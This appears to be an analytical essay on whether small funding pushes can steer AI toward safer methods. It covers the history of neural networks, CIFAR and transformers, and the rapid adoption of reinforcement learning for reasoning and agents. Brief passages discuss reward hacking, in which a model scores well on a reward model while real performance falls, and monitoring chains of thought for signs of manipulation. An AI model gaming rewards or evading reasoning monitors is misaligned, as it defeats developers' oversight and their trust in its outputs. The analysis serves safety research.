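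*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to be more hopeful. It models an AI provider that sells access to businesses that bear some of the costs of unsafe behaviour and will therefore pay more for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety without a subsidy, and competition between the businesses generally increases that investment. Audits and fines can increase it further, but they reduce the profits from using the model and may slow its adoption. However, the market incentive doesn't cover harm to people who aren't customers.

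Some additions could survive without continuing support. Once someone has written the software to seal off the tests, a company may keep using it because removing it would be inconvenient. The permanent subsidy in the energy model pays for new research as the economy grows, not for keeping an old filter in place. But a fixed safeguard may not be enough for AI. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on measuring progress in safety, argues that some safety problems disappear as models become more capable, while others get worse or newly appear. Work on the new problems would need continued funding.

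A safer substitute may also be harder to improve than the standard method, in which case temporary support for it could last a very long time. If research on it were half as likely to succeed and the 35-year example were otherwise unchanged, then with ε at 3 the safer method would have to get 68 per cent ahead of the standard method before it could attract researchers without a subsidy. That would take about 122 years. With ε at 10, a lead of 12 per cent would be enough, but it would still take about 81 years.

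It also matters who receives the money. The subsidy in the energy model goes to a type of research, whereas an AI funder may have to choose between rival companies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between such companies and finds that supporting a developer often helps if it is much more concerned about safety than its competitors, but can often make matters worse if it is only somewhat more concerned. This is a reason to fund the safer method directly, in a form any developer can use.

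An intervention may not need to redirect everyone at first. The working-paper version by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) adds a second country and finds that regulation in the North alone may avert a disaster if the two inputs are close enough substitutes. By analogy, if a few leading developers made a safer AI method competitive and shared enough of what they learned, others might copy it.

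### How much do gains spill over?

In the main version of the energy model, progress in coal technology does not improve wind technology. Progress spreads more easily between AI methods, which may share chips and training problems.

Suppose half of each method's yearly progress also benefits the other. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay would then reduce the safer method from 50 per cent of its rival's level to 45 per cent, instead of 41 per cent. Subsidised research on the safer method would also improve the rival, so catching up would take 70 years instead of 35. Spillovers therefore weaken the case for hurrying, but they also make a push less effective. If all progress spilled over, neither method would gain on the other.

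Acemoglu and colleagues say their main results hold with some spillovers, as long as the clean technology can eventually advance mostly on its own. For AI, that makes it important to fund work that mainly helps the safer approach. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) similarly recommends that safety research in general improve safety relative to capability and leave general capability to others. In its example, more accurate image classifiers may also be better at detecting unusual inputs, but a method that only raises accuracy doesn't make a model safer than it would have been by default.

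*Safetywashing* proposes that anyone who introduces a safety test should report how closely its scores correlate with general capability. A funder could use that correlation to evaluate a grant. If the scores mostly rise with capability, the grant may be funding progress that would have happened anyway and that helps the rival method just as much.

### Does a new paradigm reset the gap?

The energy model does not include paradigm transitions, but its best argument for concentrating a push in one is that the subsidy needed could fall sharply. If a new AI paradigm made much of the earlier work on the standard method useless, a safer alternative might go very quickly from 50 to 90 per cent of its rival's level. The subsidy needed would then drop from 152 to 15 per cent with ε at 3, or from 6,300 to 88 per cent with ε at 10.

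A transition could also widen the gap. If the new paradigm made knowledge about the safer method obsolete but left knowledge about its rival intact, the safer method might fall from 50 to 25 per cent of its rival's level. With ε at 3, the subsidy needed would then rise to 535 per cent. Before relying on a transition, a funder would need to know which method's knowledge base it would make obsolete.

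Developers may also abandon an old method without any intervention. In a version of the energy model where the dirty input uses a fuel that becomes more expensive to extract, research eventually moves to clean technology without a policy, as long as the clean and dirty inputs are substitutes. AI developers might similarly abandon a method when further gains from it become too expensive. But the model has only one alternative, a clean one, while AI developers may have several, and the most profitable need not be the safest. A funder could then let the old method decline and try to influence which alternative replaces it, while none is far ahead of the others.

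The time available may be short. The table covers 35 years because it assumes progress of 2 per cent a year. If a method doubled in quality every year, a supported alternative that was half as good could catch up in one year. But an unsupported one would fall as far behind in three and a half months as the clean technology does in ten years.

If a new paradigm can erase the standard method's lead, it can also erase the lead of a safer method that has since overtaken the standard one. Even if each intervention is short, it might need repeating at every transition, so a funder would have to keep money and expertise available permanently.

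## Did small pushes shape earlier AI paradigms?

Every frontier model today is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. But for most of the period from the late 1960s to 2012, most AI researchers expected this approach to fail. Popular histories often blame its decline on one book and credit its revival to a small Canadian research programme. If both stories are right, a small push has twice changed the field's direction.

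But a push can have two quite different effects. It may steer AI research, meaning that without the push a different method would have become standard and remained so. Or it may only speed AI up, meaning that the same method would have become standard anyway, some years later.

### The perceptron controversy

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a simplified model of a nerve cell. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns from examples by adjusting the weights. The rival approach, symbolic AI, used programs that manipulated symbols according to rules.

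A single perceptron can't learn some simple tasks. For example, it can't learn to control a hall light that should be on when exactly one of two switches is up. When both switches are down, the weighted total is 0, so the threshold must be at least 0 to keep the light off. Each switch's weight must exceed the threshold, because either switch alone should turn the light on. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so the light is wrongly on when both switches are up. A second layer solves the problem: one unit detects that at least one switch is up, another detects that both are, and a final unit turns the light on when the first is active and the second isn't.

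Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved broader limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) summarises their result as showing that a perceptron could not compute various quantities unless it was connected to all of its inputs. Adding more layers was another way around this limit, but researchers dismissed it as computationally intractable.

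*Perceptrons* took little more than two academics' time, and neural networks did lose most of their support around then. Whether the book was decisive is less clear, because nobody had an efficient way to train several layers. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades on neural networks at the University of Toronto, describes an inefficient way in slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*. You change one weight slightly, measure whether the network does better, and keep the change if it does. A network with a million weights would need a million such tests. Backpropagation instead compares the output with the correct answer and sends the error backwards through the layers, which calculates how changing each weight would affect the error, for all the weights at once. Hinton and his colleagues made it popular in the 1980s, although Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom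 caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that they weren't the first to discover the basic idea. The book may therefore have delayed the method by discouraging people who would otherwise have looked for it.

Later events suggest that the book didn't matter much in the long run. Neural networks fell out of favor again in the 1990s, even though they had several layers and an efficient training method by then, and no comparable book had come out against them. According to Hinton's slides, other machine learning methods worked better on the modest data sets of the time. In the 1970s, computers were far slower and data was even scarcer, so neural networks would probably have struggled whatever Minsky and Papert had written.

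### The Canadian programme

The second decline was hard on the people who stayed. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal recalls, in a quotation in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks. The students feared that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject, and reviewers often did. Yann LeCun, who had used neural networks to read handwriting at Bell Labs, stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*.

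In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organisation, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) gives CIFAR's own account of it. Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed the programme, and Hinton led it for ten years. They wanted to understand how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Early members from Canada included Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. The programme also attracted international researchers, including LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. In 2005 it held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 participants. The school has continued and now has more than 2,700 alumni.

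The programme reportedly received only about $10 million over ten years, when hardly any other organisation was backing neural networks. By contrast, Hinton's slides list about $190 million that governments and companies later promised to the Vector Institute, a single machine learning institute in Toronto. By then neural networks had already succeeded, and the aims included stopping the brain drain and training people for local industry. Mel Silverman, a physician rather than a computer scientist, recommended the programme to CIFAR partly because of the group's persistence and the respect the other scientists showed Hinton.

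The participants think the programme mattered a great deal. "This is really where the deep learning revolution started," LeCun says in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.) The programme gave scattered researchers a reason to meet and a way to recruit students when working on neural networks could harm a young person's career.

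These accounts come from people who received the money and from the organisation that gave it. Some of their dates also suggest that the work would have continued anyway. LeCun had returned to neural networks two years before the programme began. Hinton had received support from CIFAR since 1987, as well as from Canada's main science funding agency. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025) calls AI's Canadian roots undisputed, but concedes that "every success has many mothers" and mentions the view that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has received too little credit.

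### AlexNet and the hardware lottery

Neural networks returned to the mainstream in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered their network AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and got a photograph right if the correct category was among its five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time and the runner-up 26.2 per cent. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple soon "bet the farm" on neural networks, as Hinton wrote in his slides.

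The team had trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics processors sold for computer games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which is necessary both for drawing moving images in games and for multiplying inputs by weights in neural networks. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, had released software in 2007 that made the chips much easier to use for other purposes.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this kind of luck a "hardware lottery" in a 2020 paper of that name. She argued that an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies the argument to deep learning. Researchers had introduced many of its main concepts by the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until suitable chips, software and data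 arrived in the 2010s. Its success then attracted investment in more data and computing infrastructure, which made deep learning more attractive still.

The hardware lottery is mixed evidence that people can steer AI. It supports the idea that accidents can decide which method becomes standard, but this accident wasn't small. People who bought computer games had paid for decades of chip development, which no research grant of CIFAR's size could have replaced. If a funder had backed neural networks in 1990 as generously as CIFAR later did, it would probably have waited twenty years for a result.

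The choice of benchmark also mattered. ImageNet gave contestants more than a million labelled photographs to train on, which suited neural networks because they do badly on small data sets. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes path dependence in which benchmarks and particular types of model reinforce each other. Building a benchmark may therefore take fewer resources than most other ways of influencing a field, although ImageNet's creators weren't trying to promote neural networks.

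### The transformer and the cost of switching

A team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. The usual networks for translation read a sentence one word at a time, so each step depended on the one before. The transformer relies on attention, a calculation of how relevant each word is to every other. In training it can do this for all the words at once, which makes good use of graphics processors. The team trained the basic version in 12 hours on eight chips, a small experiment by today's standards.

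Something similar to the transformer would probably have appeared soon without that paper. Bengio's group had already added attention to word-by-word networks in 2014. About a month before the transformer, a team at Facebook published a translation network that also avoided reading word by word. Like the image network AlexNet, it used convolutions, which detect the same small patterns throughout an input.

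By 2022 transformers had spread well beyond language. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that transformers held the top five places on the largest image classification benchmark and led in speech recognition. They argue that this dominance depends partly on how hard it is to switch methods. Someone who tries a different kind of method lacks the software, findings and intuition that researchers have built up around neural networks, and so is likely to get worse results even if the method has more potential. Each time the field exploits known methods instead of exploring new ones, exploiting them again becomes easier.

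They support this with several cases. In metric learning, where a model learns to judge how similar two things are, a decade of apparent progress mostly disappeared once other researchers accounted for the newer methods' greater computing power. In image recognition, some of the transformer's success came from engineering improvements that also work in other networks. When researchers added a few of these to an older convolutional network, it became competitive with transformers on large image data sets.

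The image recognition case is the most useful here because two designs worked about equally well, but one had become the favourite partly for reasons unrelated to its quality. Both were neural networks, however, so we can't infer from the result whether a symbolic system would have done as well with the same investment. Fishman and Hancox-Li say the only way to find out would be to make that investment.

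Being easy to adopt isn't enough for an alternative to replace a default either. Biological neurons transform each incoming signal before adding them together, while artificial neurons usually add first. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that researchers could often copy the biological version by changing a single line of code. Few have done so, because most care about performance rather than resembling the brain. Researchers might also ignore a safer design that was just as easy to adopt if it didn't raise test scores.

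### Has AI research narrowed?

If deep learning has locked the field in, research should have become less varied since it took over. Klinger and colleagues tested this on a public archive of 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020. They began with just under 89,000 papers their authors had filed under AI categories, and added papers from other fields that used the same technical vocabulary unusually often. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics. The team discarded 193, most of which contained only generic academic phrases.

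They measured diversity in three ways: how evenly research was spread over the topics, how different the topics were from each other, and both together. On the measures that included evenness, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Several checks with other methods gave similar results, though in some cases diversity declined.

This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title suggests, since diversity rose and then levelled off. Topics are also an imperfect guide to methods. If hospitals, banks and robot makers all adopt the same kind of neural network, the range of topics grows while the range of methods shrinks. And the data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the later concentration on language models.

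Comparing company and academic work is more informative. Companies accounted for about 10 per cent of institutional participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company involvement, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, online advertising and the hardware for deep learning. Academic researchers worked relatively more on health, law and ethics, and on techniques outside deep learning.

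Company papers were also more influential, averaging 26.5 citations compared with 13.6 for other papers, although the medians were only 1 and 0. Company involvement was still associated with roughly twice as many citations after the team controlled for topic and year of publication. This may be because companies set the agenda, or because they hire researchers whose work would have been influential anyway. About 60 per cent of company papers had a university co-author, often from an elite American institution.

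The study's comparison of 188 individual organisations deserves little weight. The team reported that companies were less diverse after allowing for how much they published, but several of the estimates marked as statistically significant have t-values below 1, meaning that they are smaller than their standard errors. Universities such as Stanford and MIT were among the least diverse organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so being a company may matter less than being at the centre of the field.

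### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained the field's history very differently in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers prefer to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation outperforms theirs.

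Chess is one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human-like understanding of the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods similarly displaced programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep Dojo quotes LeCun making much the same point about neural networks, that arguments for classical systems become moot with lots of data and very large networks on very fast computers.

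If Sutton is right, funders have little influence over which approach wins, because hand-built knowledge will lose once computation is cheap enough, however long they fund it. His account explains the recovery of neural networks better than grants do, since the grants began long before the recovery and computation became cheap enough only around the time of the recovery.

However, "more computation" always means more computation on existing chips. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change. These networks use much less energy than ordinary neural networks, but they are difficult to run on standard hardware and have never become popular. So the hardware lottery may determine which methods benefit from the bitter lesson.

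Sutton's argument also concerns very broad families of methods, mainly search and learning. It doesn't predict which of two learning methods will become standard when both improve with more computation. Many choices that matter for safety are of this kind. For example, a reasoning model can use extra computation whether it works in readable text or in internal states, so Sutton's argument alone doesn't settle which one developers will use.

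### Did Canada choose the winner?

Several kinds of evidence could show whether a push determined which method succeeded or only made it succeed sooner. One is whether anyone else was working on the same method, as others were in the Canadian case. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and used them to win a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, the year before AlexNet. The group built on designs that LeCun and others had developed long before the 2004 programme.

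The effect of a small push also depends on whether the method needs something the push doesn't supply. Hinton had CIFAR's support in the 1990s too, but neural networks still lost to other methods. They succeeded when large data sets and fast chips became available, neither of which came from CIFAR.

Neural networks also started far behind. In 2004 other methods had most of the researchers and most of the money, and in Arthur's model such a lead would normally have grown. AlexNet overcame it with one large, public improvement in performance, which persuaded people who had spent years ignoring the approach. This suggests that the programme did not choose the winner, because if it had, neural networks should have spread through an early lead in users, tools and staff.

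As with the alternatives to light-water reactors, nobody has developed the losing methods far enough to show whether they could have done as well. But the programme can hardly have caused them to lose, because it took very little away from them.

CIFAR therefore probably brought deep learning forward, perhaps by a few years, and had some influence on where it developed and who led it. That may still have been an extraordinary return on $10 million, but it affected the field's speed more than its direction. A fair estimate of the return should also count CIFAR's other programmes. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls this one CIFAR's most notable success, which implies that the others achieved less. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding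 to CIFAR* puts the organisation's core budget in a later period at about $21 million a year. If CIFAR had to fund everything on that scale for a decade to find one such success, the cost was closer to $200 million.

Small pushes are more likely to have affected which methods won within deep learning, where the alternatives were closer in quality. The best candidate is the adoption of transformers for images, since improved convolutional networks also performed well. Even there, the influence came from large companies with their own engineers and chips. Klinger and colleagues warn that most public research budgets are now small beside those of the big technology companies. In 2004, about $1 million a year was a large share of neural network funding, and a funder today would have to look for a similarly neglected part of the field to have that much influence with a small budget.

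## How quickly did reasoning and agent training settle into standard practice?

Neural networks took decades to become the standard method in AI. Many developers adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning within about eight months of one company's announcement, and large-scale agent training followed within another year. Anyone who hoped to influence these methods had far less time than CIFAR did. Developers agreed on some choices almost at once but were still changing others in 2026.

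### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best American high school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average. The full o1, which was not yet publicly available, solved 74 per cent, and o1-preview solved about 45 per cent. Accuracy improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

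OpenAI disclosed very little that would help anyone copy this. It did not reveal the algorithm, what it had rewarded, or how much human feedback it had used. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example. It argued that monitoring requires the model to express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with policies or please users.

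In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) objected that developers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't read. He took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company didn't want rivals to train models on that reasoning.

Specialists outside OpenAI could only guess at how o1 worked. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an Interconnects newsletter article written just after the launch, suggested that o1 generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them. It concluded that open developers would need good reward models for individual steps, and that o1 would be harder to copy than ChatGPT. *o1 a technical primer* instead took the view that o1 used no explicit search and had learned to explore alternatives within its chain of thought. A funder seeking expert advice that autumn could easily have heard either account.

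### Rewarding steps or only results

Suppose a model is asked to calculate 3 × 8 − 4. It writes that 3 × 8 is 26, then that 26 − 4 is 20. The answer is right because the two mistakes cancel out. A reward based only on the final answer gives this full marks, while a reward for each step penalises both mistakes.

Researchers had been comparing the two approaches since at least November 2022, when *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* appeared. The best-known comparison is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of many solutions written by a language model. On recent mathematics and science exams,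 the model trained on steps picked a correct solution 73 per cent of the time, and the other 64 per cent. The researchers also favoured rewarding steps for safety reasons, because it is easier for people to interpret and directly rewards reasoning they endorse.

This was a promising result for the safer option, but it had two limits. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well the reward models picked from finished solutions, and deliberately did not use them to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Having people label each step was also expensive, whereas a computer could check final answers for almost nothing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (June 2024) was still addressing how to do without human labels three months before o1.

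*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct final answers and a simple layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question 16 times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts are right and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every word in an attempt gets the same score, so nobody has to work out which step went wrong. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, each attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing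 from the question.

DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, and reported that this was unsuccessful. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or tell whether it is correct. Using a reward model to judge steps also invites reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. DeepSeek also failed with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and had worked well in the board game Go. This was partly because text can branch in far more ways than a game.

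DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not show these approaches could never work. One company's experience isn't a controlled comparison, and a team with cheaper step labels might have done better. Still, OpenAI had released all of its labels to other researchers in 2023, 16 months before o1. This subsidised the safer option, rewarding steps, but did not make it the standard. Developers still had to pay to label further steps, much like the safety tax in the earlier example where most adopters naturally prefer the rival technology.

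### Where human feedback went

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of more conversational reasoning and added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent without hurting mathematics scores, but slightly reduced coding scores. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people preferred reading the resulting text.

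DeepSeek used human preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. With more of this training, the model began to exploit the reward model, whose scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains the order similarly: automatic checks build up fragile reasoning skills first, and preference rewards become feasible once those skills are solid.

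DeepSeek also differed from OpenAI on whether to train the reasoning itself. It based its helpfulness reward only on the final summary, but its harmlessness reward on the entire response, including the chain of thought. OpenAI had ruled out such training four months earlier so that the chain of thought could still be monitored. The two companies that did most to establish reasoning models therefore began with different defaults on a choice that affects how far people can trust the reasoning they read.

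### The first hundred days

The transition was already under way when DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba's Qwen team had released a preview of its QwQ reasoning model in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes it in a comparison. According to the references in *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its Kimi k1.5 paper, on scaling up reinforcement learning, in the same month as R1, and Qwen followed with QwQ-32B in March. Given the timing, Moonshot is very unlikely to have copied R1. At least four developers were therefore working on the method within about four months of o1-preview.

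R1 made it much easier for others to train reasoning models, because anyone could download it and read its reasoning in full. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce R1 by May. DeepSeek had not released its training data or many of its settings, but several teams reached comparable performance with open data. The survey describes eight data sets from outside DeepSeek, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million. All eight contain at least some reasoning generated by R1, and many took their problems from the same collection, NuminaMath.

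This is an example of a default spreading through data. If R1 reasons in one consistent language, a model trained to imitate its reasoning will probably do the same, whether or not its developers considered the question. DeepSeek's decision to accept slightly lower coding scores may therefore have made reasoning more readable in many models besides its own, though a bad default could have spread just as easily.

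Imitation was popular because it was cheap and worked well. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems, while large-scale reinforcement learning on a base model of the same size reached only 47 per cent. But the original training wasn't very expensive either. A longer, revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $294,000, excluding the base model and assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. Once DeepSeek had decided what to reward, the main training runs took less than two weeks, with about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and about 80 more hours for R1.

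A well-informed outsider could perhaps have paid for a similar run with different rewards, but a cheaper pilot might have been misleading. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the method only began to work well when the company moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more. However, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Qwen had released in August 2024 reached 22.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own finished version. Somebody who happened to pick that model could have found evidence for the method on a small budget before o1.

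### From answers to actions

Neither o1-preview nor R1 could use tools when it came out. In the peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (September 2025) wrote that it was "not hard" to build an RL environment for tool use and that they expected to add the ability in the next version. Software engineering was more difficult because the programs took so long to test. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. If each had needed ten minutes of testing, a single machine would have taken about a hundred years to run the tests. Developers therefore had to run huge numbers of simulated work environments at once, which is a different engineering problem from checking answers to exam questions.

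Researchers took up reasoning and agent training during 2025. Moonshot subtitled its paper on Kimi K2, the successor to k1.5, "Open agentic intelligence". In October, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) addressed how to scale up reinforcement learning, and in November *RLVE* (2025) proposed doing so with adaptive environments whose results a computer can verify.

The best evidence on when demand grew comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and environments to developers including Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. Its head of product for agents and environments told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning. Six months earlier, in about August 2025, the share had probably been less than a quarter. If Scale's other work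 stayed constant, its reinforcement learning work must have more than tripled.

That is a rapid change, and the figure is fairly strong evidence that several large developers were moving in the same direction. But it covers only one contractor's workload, as estimated by an executive who sells environments. It doesn't mean that developers spent half their computing power on reinforcement learning. The share would also have risen if customers had stopped buying other kinds of data from Scale.

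Each environment takes a lot of work to build. To train a model to use a banking website, Kantrowitz explains, people have to build almost every step a user might take. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the strategy as a bet on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of diverse environments. The hope is that a model trained on enough of them will learn to handle long, open-ended work in general.

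The same essay argues that tasks need to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because each copy can have its own identical set of files. Real shopping websites will block a thousand automated customers, so developers have to build imitation ones. Winning an election can't be practised this way. This matters for steering because the training method influences what developers train their models to do, and work that nobody can simulate will tend to get less attention.

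By September 2026, combining the transformer with reinforcement learning seemed ordinary. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, called it "basically the current recipe" in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

### How long were the choices open?

The table dates each choice from its first clear public appearance. The settlement dates are estimates based mostly on developers who publish their methods. Other developers may have decided earlier.

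| Choice | First public appearance | When most developers had settled it | Who settled it | Could outsiders have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward each step or only the result | November 2022 | Spring 2025, in favour of results | DeepSeek, whose recipe others copied; OpenAI's choice is undisclosed | They knew the question from 2022, but had no proven large-scale recipe until January 2025 |
| Use human preferences throughout reasoning training or mainly at the end | January 2025, as part of a full recipe | Probably spring 2025, mainly at the end | DeepSeek, for developers who followed its recipe | Only from January 2025 |
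| Train on long tasks with tools | September 2024, as an expected next step | About February 2026 | Large developers, with contractors such as Scale AI | They knew the direction early, but not the scale |
| Show or hide the raw reasoning | September 2024 | Not settled | Each company for itself | Yes, by using the product |
| Reward or penalise the content of the reasoning | September 2024 | Not settled | Each company for itself | Only if the company disclosed it |
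| Which reinforcement learning algorithm to use | 2024, when GRPO joined older methods | Not settled | Each research team | Yes, where teams published |
| Use reinforcement learning during pretraining | June 2025 | Not settled by October 2025 | Nobody yet | Yes, from research papers |

The choice between steps and results was publicly open for about two and a half years, from November 2022 to May 2025. For most of that time, few developers had a reason to care, because nobody had shown that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning worked. After o1-preview showed that it did, the choice stayed open for about eight months, but outsiders had no recipe to work from for the first four. They therefore had both a proven method and a practice that hadn't yet settled only from roughly January to May 2025.

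Agent training allowed more time, probably in part because building environments takes longer than copying a reward rule. About 17 months passed between o1-preview, which had no tools, and Scale's statement, or 13 months counting from R1. The direction was also easier to foresee. The Interconnects article predicted within days of o1's launch that tool use would come, and DeepSeek named it as a gap.

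These periods overstate how much time there was to influence the first developer's decision. OpenAI must have chosen its rewards well before September 2024, and at that point only its own staff could have argued for something else. Developers could still change course after these periods ended, however, so there was more time to influence later decisions.

### Which choices hardened?

The practice of rewarding results has lasted longest. Developers were still building on it in September 2026, some 20 months after R1. They may still find it the best method available, so its persistence doesn't prove lock-in. Researchers also keep returning to ideas that DeepSeek set aside. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), for example, brings branching back into training on verifiable rewards, though in a different form from the search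 that failed for R1. If tree methods made it easy to tell which steps had helped, the case for rewarding steps might partly recover.

The details of training have hardly settled. Zhang and colleagues found many teams making small changes to GRPO and to PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. A team can switch algorithms between models and keep its training problems and checking software.

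Even the place of reinforcement learning in training is uncertain. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, proposed having the model reason about each next word of ordinary text and rewarding it for predicting correctly. *RLP* (2025) proposed rewarding reasoning during pretraining in a different way, without a checker. If either became standard, models would learn to reason much earlier in training, and developers might have more to undo when they add safeguards at the end.

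The decision to show or hide a model's reasoning is partly reversible. OpenAI could reveal the chain of thought in its next model, but DeepSeek can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Environments are the most likely place for defaults to become hard to change next, because they accumulate. Suppose it takes an engineer one day to seal off the tests in an environment. Ten environments would take two working weeks, and 3,000 would take about 12 years. A contractor that supplies several developers could influence all of them at once by making sealed tests its normal practice. Sealing tests early would save less work if one piece of shared software could seal thousands of environments together, or if AI systems became good enough at coding to rebuild them, as the Dwarkesh Podcast essay predicts for imitation websites.

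Developers are also beginning to want different training environments. Scale's executive told Kantrowitz that some companies were concentrating on coding and others on business customers or consumers, and that their models were diverging more than they had been a year earlier. A norm about which tasks to train on would therefore have trouble spreading, but a norm about how to score tasks could still apply to all developers.

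## How does safety research become part of a new method's defaults?

A safety technique can become routine in four ways. It may make the product better, come with code or data that developers already use, or improve a score that customers expect developers to report. The people who developed it may also work on the team building the new method.

RLHF is the best-documented case. It began as safety research, and OpenAI was using it in products about five years after the first major experiments. Safety researchers still disagree about whether that was a success.

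### Three kinds of safety tax

Which of these ways is open to a technique depends on its safety tax. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes a post by Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, that divides the tax into three parts. A performance tax makes the model worse at some tasks. A development tax is the cost of staff, computing power and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax delays the model's release.

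Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power the safer model needs to match the original. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it needs twice as much, which is a tax of 100 per cent. If it has to write four answers to one question in ten, it needs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike gave 40 per cent for this case, and a reader corrected him.)

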